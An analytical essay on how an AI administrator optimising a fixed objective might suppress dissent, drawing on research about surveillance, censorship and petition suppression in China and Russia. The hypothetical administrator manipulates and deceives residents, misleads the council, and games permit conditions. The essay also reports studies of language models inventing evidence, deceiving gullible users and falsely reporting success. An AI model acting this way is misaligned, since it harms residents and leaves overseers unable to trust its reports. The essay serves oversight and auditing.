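A legal limit on punishment would constrain the administrator more. If the law capped severity at 1, the resident with a desired dissent of 0.9 and a boldness of 5 would keep protesting even under perfect surveillance. But an administrator that had reached the cap would still have reasons to watch people more closely and to act before they assembled.

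### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether better surveillance reduces unrest in practice. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news events. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases by the police and other security bodies from facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

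Local authorities bought more police AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. This pattern makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because places with a lot of police AI may have bought it in response to unrest.

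Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem, because it affects whether people gather but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They estimated how favourable local conditions were to unrest from 18 weather measures and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they checked whether favourable conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

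An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone did not effectively reduce unrest. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result is probably not due to modern local governments being better run.

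Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. An optimiser would favour this arrangement because a desk officer with a matching system can identify the dozen people who organise most of the marches, while a patrol can watch one square. Visiting a dozen homes also takes far less police time than cordoning off 3,000 marchers.

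The evidence is limited because the places that bought more AI were not a random selection, even though the weather is close to random. Beraja and colleagues tested several other explanations, including past unrest and the career incentives of local politicians, but could not exclude every one. Their estimate for AI without cameras is also imprecise, and is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in only two of the four main versions. They found that AI can make suppression more effective when human officials have already decided on it, which corresponds to a lower p1 in the barrier formula. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

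Agencies in democracies use similar tools. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that American immigration agents in Minneapolis were using facial recognition to identify protesters as well as people they suspected of being in the country illegally. In that case, people chose whom to target and used the software to identify them.

### Why prevention is cheap and hard to see

When Zimbabwe's authorities heard in March 2011 that the opposition was planning a march, they mobilised riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds in front of the international press. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, note that the United States expressed concern about the first episode but imposed new sanctions after the second. They also find that, across countries, violence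 and arrests at protests predict sanctions, but preventive repression does not.

Preventive repression takes little effort, partly because the authorities act early, when they face a few organisers instead of a crowd. It also leaves little to film. A government can hardly deny shooting at marchers, but it can close a square and cite repairs or public health.

Andirin and colleagues model the decision as a game. The opposition can announce a protest, plan one in secret, which lowers its payoff, or do nothing. The regime gathers what clues it can and decides whether to block the protest, for example by closing public spaces or cutting off communications. If blocking lowers the regime's payoff by ρ and a protest would lower it by L, the regime blocks whenever it thinks the probability of a protest is above ρ/L.

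In the flood barrier example, suppose the administrator would lose 30 points if a march happened and 5 points for blocking it in advance. The administrator then blocks any march it considers more than 17 per cent likely. If software reduces the loss from blocking to 1 point, the cutoff drops to about 3 per cent. It therefore blocks more marches, many of which would never have happened, and these false alarms can provoke new opposition.

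A regime that blocks every protest it foresees will face only unexpected ones. Organisers learn this, so they stop announcing protests and either plan in secret or give up. Protests are therefore hard to predict in countries that rely heavily on prevention. Andirin and colleagues use this predictability to measure how much a government prevents protests, which governments try to hide. If outsiders can regularly predict protests, the regime probably can too, and it must be choosing not to block them.

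The data are security alerts from 2010 to 2019 by Crisis24, a company that warns business clients about disruption. On the main index, a country scores 0 for a month in which the alerts gave advance warning of at least one protest that then took place, and 1 otherwise. In Bahrain in 2011, the index jumped during martial law even though protests continued. In Thailand, it showed prevention continuing on and off after martial law formally ended in April 2015, as people there reported at the time.

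A score of 1 may overstate how preventive a regime is, because a month without announced protests might be one when few people had a grievance. The alerts also miss many smaller protests, and they included only 24 per cent of the big-city protests in a specialist database on Iran. The index is probably more useful for following one country over time than for judging a single quiet month.

The model also predicts that a regime will turn to prevention if open force has worse consequences for it. Suppose a city's mandate deducts points from its AI administrator for every injury at a demonstration but none for refusing a permit. There might be fewer injuries, but the administrator would have more reason to prevent demonstrations. An auditor would then learn little from the number of marches police had broken up, and more from whether residents still dared to announce marches in advance.

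### What a refused permit does to a protest

Refusing a permit often fails to stop a protest. Tertytchnaya, in *This Rally Is Not Authorized*, reports that about one in three protests in Russia in 2017 went ahead without authorisation. A refusal can still help the authorities by making the protesters less popular. That would matter to an AI administrator, because an unpopular protest is less likely to sway the council.

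Tertytchnaya examined the anti-corruption rallies that supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny held in 207 places on 12 June 2017. The organisers and demands were the same everywhere, but local authorities authorised only some of the rallies. They moved several to the edge of town or to an early hour, and the one in Kazan took place at seven in the morning. In a national survey later that month, average approval of the protesters on a four-point scale was about 2.7 in places with authorised rallies and 2.3 in places with unauthorised ones.

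The authorities might have granted permits where the protesters were already popular. Tertytchnaya found no sign of this in the location of Navalny's campaign offices or in the opposition's share of the vote, but neither measures popularity directly. Only about 9 per cent of the respondents lived in places with an authorised rally, so the evidence from those places is also limited.

An experiment in 2020 avoids the problem of local differences. Tertytchnaya gave 1,605 Russians a description of an imaginary protest, randomly varying whether the authorities had authorised it, whether protesters clashed with police and whether police made arrests. Support for the protest was about 47 per cent when it was authorised and 38 per cent when it was not. Lack of authorisation lowered approval of peaceful protesters by 0.36 points on the four-point scale, but did not change approval of those who clashed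 with police. Nor did lack of authorisation affect the views of respondents who disagreed that protesters must always obey the law.

Refusing permits also lowered approval of the authorities, and by more than it lowered approval of the protesters. A mayor would care about this loss, but an administrator rewarded only for a barrier would care only if its unpopularity threatened the barrier or the mandate.

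Tertytchnaya suggests that a refusal can affect how the Russian public sees protesters because the authorities also approved many protests, sometimes by groups they had refused on other occasions. Where a government refuses everything, the public learns nothing about the protesters from one more refusal. An optimiser would therefore have a reason to approve most applications, starting with those that threaten it least. Russian officials have similarly distinguished between protests by subject. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the war in Ukraine was a red-flag issue and that permitted rallies were mostly about matters such as planning decisions, landfill sites and working conditions.

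### Officials who carry out the orders

A government that relies on human officials to refuse permits cannot be sure that they will. *Functionaries of Repression*, a working draft by Ritter and Tertytchnaya, models a regime that orders officials to prevent protest and decides how much protest it will accept in a district before punishing the official in charge. Some officials share the regime's aim, while others would rather allow some protests. Permit offices cannot prevent certain protests, such as a nationally coordinated day of action by determined groups. Well-informed officials know when such a protest is coming to their district, but the regime does not.

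Officials who share the regime's aim always repress as much as they can. Those who disagree with it will mostly obey if the punishment is heavy enough. But when a well-informed official knows that no unpreventable protest is coming, they can approve a protest that could be prevented and let the regime assume that nobody could have stopped it. The regime may tolerate this because punishing every official whose district has a protest would mean losing many loyal ones. Ritter and Tertytchnaya report that data on Russian governors in 2017 and 2018, including permit refusals on three days of national protest, support their account.

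An AI permit system would close this gap. If every branch office runs the same software with the same objective, every official is loyal in the model's sense, and no clerk approves a march out of sympathy. The fall in police hiring in China similarly leaves fewer officers who might refuse an order. However, software can keep a record of each decision and how it was made, which is a disadvantage for a government with something to hide.

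In 2022, officials in Henan province used the Covid health code system to suppress a protest. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' deposits in April, and in June depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Many found that the health codes on their phones had turned red. A red code kept its holder off public transport and out of most public buildings, and could lead to quarantine. The city's disciplinary commission found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of the officials.

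Nobody had to ban an assembly or send police to the station. Each depositor received what looked like a personal medical status, so the group had no single refusal to appeal. The scheme came to light because it crudely turned codes red for many people who were linked by their banks and not by any infection. It also failed to end the protests. Depositors demonstrated in Zhengzhou again in July. Men in plain clothes broke up the demonstration by force, and regulators then announced that they would start repaying the smaller accounts.

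### A permit office that refuses nothing

Refusing a protest permit can reveal the motive for the refusal. New Eastern Europe (2026) describes how Russian authorities rejected a rally against the blocking of the messaging service Telegram, arguing that the rally's purpose violated the "principle of legality" because it opposed the actions of the state telecommunications regulator. An AI permit office could achieve much the same result while approving every application, so there would be no refusal to reveal its motive.

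Suppose the council will vote on a Thursday evening on whether to add river access to the flood-barrier mandate. The residents apply to march along the main street to the city hall that afternoon. The rules allow the permit office to change the route, propose another date, require insurance and ask for missing information. All of these powers have proper uses. But this office is part of the AI administrator, so it searches the permitted combinations of conditions for the one with the highest expected score under the mandate. The result might look like this:

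| Condition | Stated reason | Chance that the residents stop the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| March through the industrial estate | Buses and ambulances need the main street | 24% |
| March on Saturday | Police are covering a football match on Thursday | 9% |
| Insure against damage | The forecast shows some risk of disorder | 5% |
| Wait for approval until Thursday | The form lacked a plan for stewards | 2% |

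The numbers are invented, and each row adds its condition to the ones above. The change of date does the most damage because the council will have voted by Saturday. The new route hides the march from passers-by, the insurance uses up money the residents had set aside for leaflets, and the late approval leaves them two days to tell people where to meet. Together the conditions are as effective as the refusals and obstruction in the earlier calculation, and they may well carry a penalty of less than 5 points, because residents who have received a permit would find it hard to complain to a court.

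All the stated reasons can be true. The buses do run along the main street, and the police are at the football. A busy city offers several good reasons for almost any permit condition, so the system can pick a real reason for whichever condition scores best. Its code doesn't have to mention protest either. A system that had learned from past projects which permit conditions tended to precede on-time construction could make the same choices.

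The reason for a delay is especially hard to judge from outside. During the pandemic, the department that issued protest permits in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk closed for months. "It was impossible to get anything authorized then," a local deputy, Anton Kartavin, told The Moscow Times. The closure may have been a genuine health measure, but it had the same effect on organisers as a ban.

Insurance and fees raise a different problem, because even an accurate forecast can be unfair. A march that angers many people is more likely to end in trouble, so a system that charges according to risk will charge unpopular groups more. In Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement (1992), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a county official adjust the fee for a march to the expected cost of keeping order. The official would have had to estimate how hostile the public would be to the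 marchers' message, so the fee would have depended on what they said. An AI permit office could make such estimates for every application without anyone noticing.

A charity run on the same street on the same Thursday would help test whether traffic decided the permit. If the run gets the main street and the march does not, traffic was probably not the deciding reason. Comparing marches for and against the government would be less informative, because the administrator has a reason to burden only marches that threaten the barrier.

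There may also be too few marches that threaten the barrier to establish a pattern. Suppose that this year the office changed the dates of one in five ordinary marches and two of the three that threatened the barrier. If it treated all marches alike, it would still change at least two of those three dates about 10 per cent of the time, so the auditor could not rule out chance. An auditor with access to the system's records could learn more from the options it rejected, such as a Thursday march along the main street that met every safety rule but had a lower expected score for the barrier.

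## How would the incentive shape control of information?

Permit conditions affect people who have already decided to march. An administrator that also runs the city's website, app or notice board can act earlier by influencing what residents hear and believe. It can keep them from finding out who else would march, choose which results they see, or change what they want from the river. The rule (p0 − p1)V > c applies here too, and c is small because software can write or hide a message with very few resources.

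### Stopping people from coordinating

Few people want to be alone at a protest. Suppose half of the residents who see a call to gather are willing to march, but only if they expect at least 300 people to turn up. The app shows how many people have viewed the call. If 600 have viewed it, the willing residents expect 300 marchers, and the march goes ahead. If the administrator ranks the call lower and only 500 people view it, they expect 250 and stay at home. The administrator has prevented the march by cutting the call's audience by a sixth, without deleting anything or changing anyone's opinion of the barrier.

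Chinese censors seem to have concentrated on this kind of coordination. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game, and included 87 bursts of discussion. For each burst, they subtracted the percentage of posts censors removed at other times from the percentage removed during the burst.

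The difference averaged 27 percentage points for bursts about events with "collective action potential", such as protests, news of people who had organised protests before, and nationalist causes that had drawn crowds in the past. It was −1 point for bursts about government policy and −4 for bursts about other news.

Criticising the state made no measurable difference to whether a post was removed. In three cases with collective action potential, the censors removed about 80 per cent of posts, whether the posts attacked or supported the state. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy and corruption, they removed about 10 per cent of both kinds. One post that stayed online said a city's officials all had mistresses. The censors took down another that praised the government's record on housing demolition, apparently because it discussed a man who had set off bombs over a demolition.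 They also removed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had sent crowds to the shops.

This method could not detect posts that software had blocked before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). Between April and July 2013 they submitted 1,200 posts of their own to 100 social media sites, randomly varying the subject and whether a post supported the government. Posts about current collective-action events were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other current events. Supporting the government had no clear effect. Two-thirds of the sites used software to hold back some posts for review, but it relied on crude keyword matching, and the pattern came almost entirely from the people who read the posts.

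Neither study could measure what people never wrote for fear of arrest. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, contrasts this explanation with a rival one, that the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

King and colleagues suggest that rulers tolerate criticism because they can use it. Angry posts about a local official may reveal corruption or incompetence, and the central government can then replace the official. Criticism can likewise help an administrator with a fixed objective find better ways to achieve it. A complaint that the contractor is pouring concrete in the rain helps it build the barrier, but a post calling the neighbours to the site on Thursday obstructs the work. If one post does both, the administrator can note the complaint and hide the post, since it benefits from the complaint even if nobody else reads it. It would leave ordinary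 complaints in public view mainly so that residents keep writing them.

The administrator would censor slightly different things from the Chinese censors. A government that fears for its survival may worry about any crowd it didn't organise, even a crowd of salt buyers. That crowd wouldn't threaten a flood barrier, but a calm technical article could if it might sway the council.

### What AI censorship can do now

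In 2011, Chinese censors usually took up to a day to remove a post. Law (2026) reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that the big Chinese platforms now use software that scans text, photographs and video in real time and can block a post before it spreads. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist, and the essay, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, draws on other people's research and on individual cases.

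Private messages can disappear too. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. One user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message appeared in the desktop version of the app but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. A second user tried the same phrase and had the same result.

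The joke didn't call on anyone to gather, so it doesn't fit the pattern that King and colleagues found. The censors' priorities may have changed since 2013. Cheaper software may also have made smaller threats worth removing, as a fall in c would in the barrier rule.

Law reports that the software still needs human reviewers to decide ambiguous cases, and that heavy censorship leaves it with fewer examples to learn from. Law also reports that people get around the filters with puns and coded phrases. In 2022, protesters against Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper.

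*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) adds that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising. The count doesn't show how many more there would have been without censorship, but it does show that the system hasn't silenced everyone. The paper also points out that removing a post can alert people that something has happened. In 2011, Chinese sites often left a notice where a post had been, sometimes decorated with cartoon police officers. Ranking a post lower avoids this problem, because the post stays up and its author sees only that few people replied.

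### Choosing what people know about results

Residents also judge a project by how it is going, and they learn much of this from the administrator. Suppose vibration from the building work has cracked 10 of the 40 houses beside the site, in a city of 20,000 homes. The administrator can truthfully report either that a quarter of the nearest houses have cracks or that the work has left 99.95 per cent of the city's homes undamaged. It estimates how each statement would affect the chance of a protest and publishes the one with the higher expected score. It can choose when to publish in the same way, for example by withholding the figures for the nearest houses until the council has voted.

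A rule against false statements would not stop the administrator from choosing which of thousands of true statements to publish. Requiring it to publish the same table every month would limit that choice more. The council needs this protection as much as the residents do, because it relies partly on the administrator's own figures when deciding whether to amend the mandate. If the administrator deleted the record of a petition, the council would underestimate how many people object.

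Publishing nothing is riskier for the administrator when people know that a figure exists. Some of the posts that King and colleagues studied in 2011 complained that battery factories had given children lead poisoning and that hospitals would not release the test results. Villagers gathered at a factory to demand answers. An administrator that foresaw such a reaction would do better to publish a reassuring selection of the results.

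The administrator might also do more than select information. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied the effects of rewarding a language model during training only for changing a listener's mind. They used an existing dataset of 1,221 courtroom games based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and a second model played a juror who stated the probability of a conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

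When a juror started at a probability of 10 per cent, the smaller of the two main models raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. After training, the model also invented more than six claims per game, up from about one. It misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to change their mind. On other tasks, such as persuading a buyer to view a house, the trained models again invented more than the untrained ones.

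Honest methods could also work, since logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief. But a fabricated argument earned the same reward as a sound one, so training could strengthen whichever was easiest for the model. Some fabrications were probably errors, because the models got worse at recognising their own false claims during training. The model invented evidence in about 73 per cent of games after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training with a stubborn one. If an AI administrator behaved similarly, the residents who were hardest to convince would get the least reliable account of the barrier.

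The prosecutors and the juror were fairly small models, and the prosecutors' only task was persuasion. An administrator scored on building barriers would first have to discover that persuasion helps raise its score. Its designers could also penalise dishonesty, though Wei and colleagues found it hard to keep their model both persuasive and honest. They got the best balance by combining such a penalty with guidance on acceptable tactics and examples of honest argument.

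An administrator that writes to each resident separately can choose to mislead only those who are likely to be fooled. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users and give everyone else proper advice, even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible. An auditor who read the messages sent to 50 randomly chosen residents would have a 36 per cent chance of selecting no one from a group that small.

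Another of their chatbots was supposed to book travel with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave the chatbot a low rating for admitting it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to carry on as if it had never tried to make one. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which could lead the user to give up the trip and have no failed booking to complain about.

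### Changing what people want

The administrator could apply the last of these tactics to the river. If the residents stopped wanting access to it, they would have no reason to march, and the administrator would have no protest to censor. It could proceed as follows:

1. Predict which wishes are likely to lead to protest.
2. Try out different messages, services and routines, in a simulation or on small groups, and measure how people's wishes change.
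3. Adopt the changes that save more points than they cost.
4. Record in the next survey that residents are content.

For example, it might close the riverside path for two summers, citing the building work, and run free buses to a lake. By the time the path reopened, some families would have got used to the lake.

Changing people's wishes takes time, so an administrator that plans far ahead has the most reason to try it. Suppose each barrier is worth 100 points, and a campaign to change people's wishes uses up 30 points but lowers the chance of losing each future barrier from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The campaign then saves an average of 20 points per barrier. The administrator would lose 10 points overall if it had one barrier to build, but would gain 10 if it had two and 170 if it had ten.

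Researchers first worked out this incentive for recommender systems, which choose what people see online. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards what they expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore easier to engage. One recommender maximised engagement at the next step, while another planned for engagement over the long run. The long-run recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-run one, by moving users towards the tastes that made them predictable. Measured by users' original tastes, the long-run recommender's choices scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the short-run one's.

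*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show why planning ahead matters. A system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first exposure scores −100, but it makes him value each later one at 100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. The paper also proves a more general result for a person whose preferences can change once and never change back. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

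A recommender's score depends on satisfying people, so it gains directly when they become easier to satisfy. The barrier administrator's score depends only on barriers. It would change residents' wishes for the same reason it would refuse a permit, whether or not the change made them happier.

If legislators try to avoid this problem by tying the objective to what people wanted when the mandate was written, they can create an incentive for a different kind of influence, as Carroll and colleagues show. In their example, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, so its best policy is to keep him one and to win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because he may repeat the preference that the system has maintained. A council that surveyed residents every five years before renewing the mandate could be misled in the same way. The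 paper compares eight objectives, including some that give no credit for changed preferences. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing.

This evidence is far removed from government. The users in the 2022 simulation were software, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planner could benefit from changing users' tastes. Evidence from current AI systems is weaker. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during an assistant's training. The model sometimes favoured answers that could take judgements or decisions away from the user, but the preference was not strong.

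*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models government directly, though without data. A ruling elite needs a majority to carry out its policy and can pay to shift public opinion. When it has no future decisions to consider, it does nothing if it already has the majority or if the shift would cost more than the policy is worth. Otherwise it shifts opinion just enough to reach 50 per cent. Suppose the policy is worth 100 units and moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*² units. The elite will then make up a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, that limit rises to 20.

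When Kunievsky's elite takes the future into account, it tends to move the public towards an even split, because it may want the opposite policy next year and a small push would then be enough. An administrator with a fixed objective will never want the opposite policy, so it has no such reason to keep people divided. It is more like the two rival elites in another version of the model, who take turns in power. Each can gain by pushing support well past 50 per cent, to a level that the other would find hard to reverse. An administrator that expected a hostile council after the next election would have a similar reason to build up more support for the barrier than it needed today.

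Governments also have good reasons to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools teach tolerance and health services discourage smoking, and that any system people use for years will influence them to some extent. They therefore want designers to limit an AI system's influence on preferences to changes that people would endorse on reflection and that don't come from manipulation. An honest exhibition about past floods could meet that standard. If it also dealt with the loss of the river, it would answer the residents' complaint, so it would not be suppression. Closing a path so that people forget the river would fail the standard and leave the complaint unanswered.

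Some wishes are hard to change by any method. Carrozza and colleagues observe that grievances over unpaid wages, demolished homes and polluted water persist despite censorship of posts about them. The owner of a cracked house will probably keep wanting repairs, whatever the city's app shows. A wish to walk by the river is easier to weaken, especially among children who have never done it.

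## Have human officials with fixed targets suppressed protest?

The closest real case is China's petition system in the 2000s. For several years, the central government ranked provinces by how many of their people petitioned disruptively in Beijing, and officials in badly ranked places risked being passed over for promotion. The official purpose was to get disputes settled locally, but many officials found it easier to stop the petitioners.

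### The petition surge of 2003–2006

A Chinese citizen with a grievance against local officials can take it to a petition office. Counties, prefectures, provinces and the main national bodies in Beijing all have one. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) traces the practice to the custom of appealing to the emperor and notes that the constitution recognises it as a right. Petitioning also helps the central government monitor local officials. A petitioner who reached the State Bureau of Letters and Visits filled in a form, had a short interview and received a referral, usually to a local government office. Petition offices often sent the referral to the people the petitioner had complained about, who often retaliated.

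Most of these complaints differ from an objection to a flood barrier. Petitioners complained about seized land, demolished homes, lost jobs and corrupt village officials, and many wanted the state to enforce its own rules. A central government that wants honest local officials should have welcomed these complaints as information about means.

The number of petitioners rose sharply in 2003, after Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao became China's leaders and presented themselves as champions of people left behind by economic reform. From late June to the end of September, the State Bureau registered nearly 60 per cent more petitions than in the same months of 2002. Registrations rose by another 58 per cent in 2004 and did not fall until the last quarter of 2006. Police officials estimated that for much of this period about 250,000 people were trying to get a hearing in the capital.

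The new leaders were fairly accommodating at first, probably because the crowds made their predecessors look bad. In early 2004, the central government even asked the city to subsidise free bus rides for petitioners visiting the ministries. But the official procedure rarely helped, so petitioners found other ways to attract attention. They wore shirts bearing the character for "wronged", scattered leaflets in Tiananmen Square, climbed its lamp posts and pretended to storm government gates. The authorities called this "non-normal petitioning" and set out to stop it.

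### A ranking that counted registrations

In September 2004, the authorities opened a holding centre at Majialou, in the Beijing suburbs. Police took non-normal petitioners there by bus, and the petitioners' home governments had to collect them and sign a contract promising to stop them petitioning. Some local officials ignored the summons, released people as soon as they left the centre, or handed the signed contract to the petitioner.

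Their attitude changed after a central committee began issuing monthly circulars in late 2004 that ranked the provinces by the number of non-normal cases registered at Majialou. A bad ranking had little immediate effect on a provincial leader's appraisal but could count against them when they sought promotion. Nearly every province then ranked its prefectures by the petitions their residents had registered in Beijing, and the prefectures pressured the counties. In 2006, central directives made control of non-normal petitioning a "hard target". Penalties for missing it ranged from a smaller bonus to dismissal and prosecution. In some places, keeping petitioners out of Beijing also carried "veto power", meaning that a county leader who failed at this could fail the whole appraisal.

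Li and colleagues found no evidence that anyone failed an appraisal because of a single petitioner, but provinces and cities did reprimand county officials by name for neglecting the petitioners assigned to them. The pressure was greatest under ambitious superiors. One prefectural party secretary in Henan hoped to join the province's standing committee and reportedly feared that rivals would exploit the prefecture's poor ranking. County leaders there learned that the mild reprimands of earlier years would no longer be enough.

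An official could lower the number of registrations by settling the grievance, keeping the petitioner at home, catching the petitioner on the way, or having the registration removed, and all four improved the ranking equally.

### Interceptions and deleted records

County leaders sent police and government staff to catch petitioners before they could register. These "retrievers" sometimes posed as petitioners and identified people from their own area by accent. They often held the people they caught in "black jails", many of which were in the basements of local governments' liaison offices in Beijing. Retrievers from different provinces paid one another to beat their petitioners, so that the victims would not recognise their attackers and sue. When someone asked one retriever whether it was legal to force a petitioner home, he compared the work to enforcing birth control, which had also been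 a hard target, and said nobody had worried about the law then either.

At politically sensitive times, some local governments set up three lines of defence. Police watched petitioners' homes around the clock and risked dismissal if anyone got away. Officers at railway and bus stations then checked passengers who fitted the description, and the liaison office in Beijing searched for anyone who got that far. Local governments also sent some persistent petitioners to labour camps and mental hospitals.

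If all this failed, officials bribed staff at the State Bureau and Majialou to delete registrations before they became permanent. They also bribed police to take detained petitioners straight to a liaison office, where nobody would register them. Police officers told Li and colleagues that the going rate was 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per petitioner. Two county officials in Henan explained the choice to their subordinates: "Cancelling registrations causes a financial loss, but not cancelling them produces a political loss."

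Registrations fell in late 2006 for the first time since the State Bureau's founding in 2000. The drop is, on its own, weak evidence that protest declined, because officials were paying clerks to delete registrations. But long-time petitioners and the Beijing police also estimated that the number of petitioners living in the capital fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and the end of 2008. Suppression therefore seems to have reduced protest as well as the official count, without settling most of the grievances.

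### Why officials did not settle the grievances

Some officials tried to address petitioners' complaints. After farmers travelled to Beijing about embezzled funds, a county party secretary in Hebei made the village secretary read out a resignation letter and then sit in silence while the farmers vented their anger. Other officials paid compensation, usually after threatening the petitioner.

But many grievances were hard to settle. A businessman from Hunan accused officials in Henan of a fraud that had bankrupted him. The rules made Hunan responsible for his petition, although its officials had no power over Henan's. Other disputes were decades old, and the evidence no longer existed. One county party secretary accepted that 80 per cent of petitioners were reasonable but said that Beijing had given officials the target without a policy for handling the other 20 per cent.

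Settling one case could also invite others. A man in Jilin wanted a city to refund 20,000 yuan that his mother had paid for retirement insurance under false pretences. The city admitted that his demand was not unreasonable but refused to pay, because tens of thousands of other retired workers had bought the same insurance under pressure. Refunding 10,000 of them would have cost 200 million yuan. Even at the top rate of 40,000 yuan, deleting his registration would have cost only twice as much as paying him and set no precedent.

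Officials also had personal reasons to avoid investigating grievances. An honest investigation might expose a colleague or a predecessor who was still powerful. The harm from repression would take years to appear, and by then the official responsible would probably be working elsewhere.

*Managing Social Stability* (2016) examines one town government, using memos of its meetings from March 2001 to October 2007, its annual reports and interviews with local officials. The study concludes that township governments tried to contain discontent instead of resolving it, for two reasons. The central government passed rules to protect petitioners while pressing local officials to discourage petitioning, and the appraisal system encouraged officials to avoid penalties in the short term. One town cannot represent the whole country, but the memos are less likely than interviews to contain excuses made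 up afterwards, because the officials wrote them at the time for their own use.

### Petitioners in the criminal courts

In December 2013, China abolished re-education through labour, under which the police could detain people for up to four years without trial. Local governments had often used it against petitioners. Feng and Zeng (2022) argue in *Stability justice* that some local governments turned to the criminal courts instead. Feng and Zeng collected 92,494 published judgments from 2014 to 2018 for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", the most common charge against petitioners. This vague offence covers assault, intimidation, damage to property and serious disorder in public places.

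In 2,314 of these cases, the charge arose at least partly from petitioning. Feng and Zeng compared them with 2,314 other cases chosen at random from the same provinces and years. They allowed for differences such as what the defendants had done, their age and education, and whether they had a lawyer. Petitioners spent about 9 weeks longer in detention before trial (the average for all defendants was 30 weeks), and their sentences were about 10 months longer (the average was 16 months). Courts gave probation to 24 per cent of petitioners and 45 per cent of the others. The evidence on probation is weaker, because the difference was not always statistically significant once Feng and Zeng allowed for other factors. In a more closely matched sample, being a petitioner lowered the odds of probation by about 30 per cent.

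Arrests of petitioners rose sharply in the two weeks before Beijing's military parade on 3 September 2015 and fell afterwards, while arrests of other defendants did not. There was no such rise in the other four years. More petitioners may have been causing trouble before the parade, so Feng and Zeng checked the dates of the alleged offences. Of the 64 petitioners police detained in the final week, 26 had allegedly committed their offences more than two months earlier. Eight of them were in custody for petitioning in the previous year.

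No court convicted anyone in the sample for petitioning alone. The judgments against petitioners were more than twice as long as the others, which suggests judges took extra care over the legal reasoning. A lawyer reading any one of them might see nothing wrong. The bias appears only when someone compares many cases, as with the permit office that always had a true reason for its conditions.

This evidence has gaps. The courts left about 27 per cent of judgments for this offence unpublished, and nobody knows how those cases differ from the published ones. The offence also covers such a wide range of conduct that petitioners may have behaved worse than other defendants in ways the data do not record. Feng and Zeng did not measure how strict each locality's petition target was, so they cannot show that the targets caused the longer sentences. Interviews with judges and prosecutors do support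 their view that courts help local governments to contain petitioners.

### After the national ranking

The State Bureau stopped ranking the provinces in 2013. The South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted* reported that many people blamed the ranking for abuse and illegal detention. According to the Star-Advertiser's *China seeks to reform its petitioning system*, Li Gao, a deputy director of the bureau, said the central government hoped the change would deter local officials from obstructing petitioners.

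In May of that year, however, the party secretary of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, called for a new monthly ranking of the city's counties and districts by the number of non-normal petitions and group petitions at the provincial capital. Dui Hua, an American human rights group, translated a newspaper column by Yao Wenhui that sets out the penalties. City leaders would invite officials from the two worst places to "tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary talk. After two bad months in a row, officials would meet the party secretary, and after three months at the top of the list, they could lose their posts. The party secretary said that the aim was to get problems solved at the grassroots. Yao replied that the national ranking had the same aim and had led officials to hide problems there.

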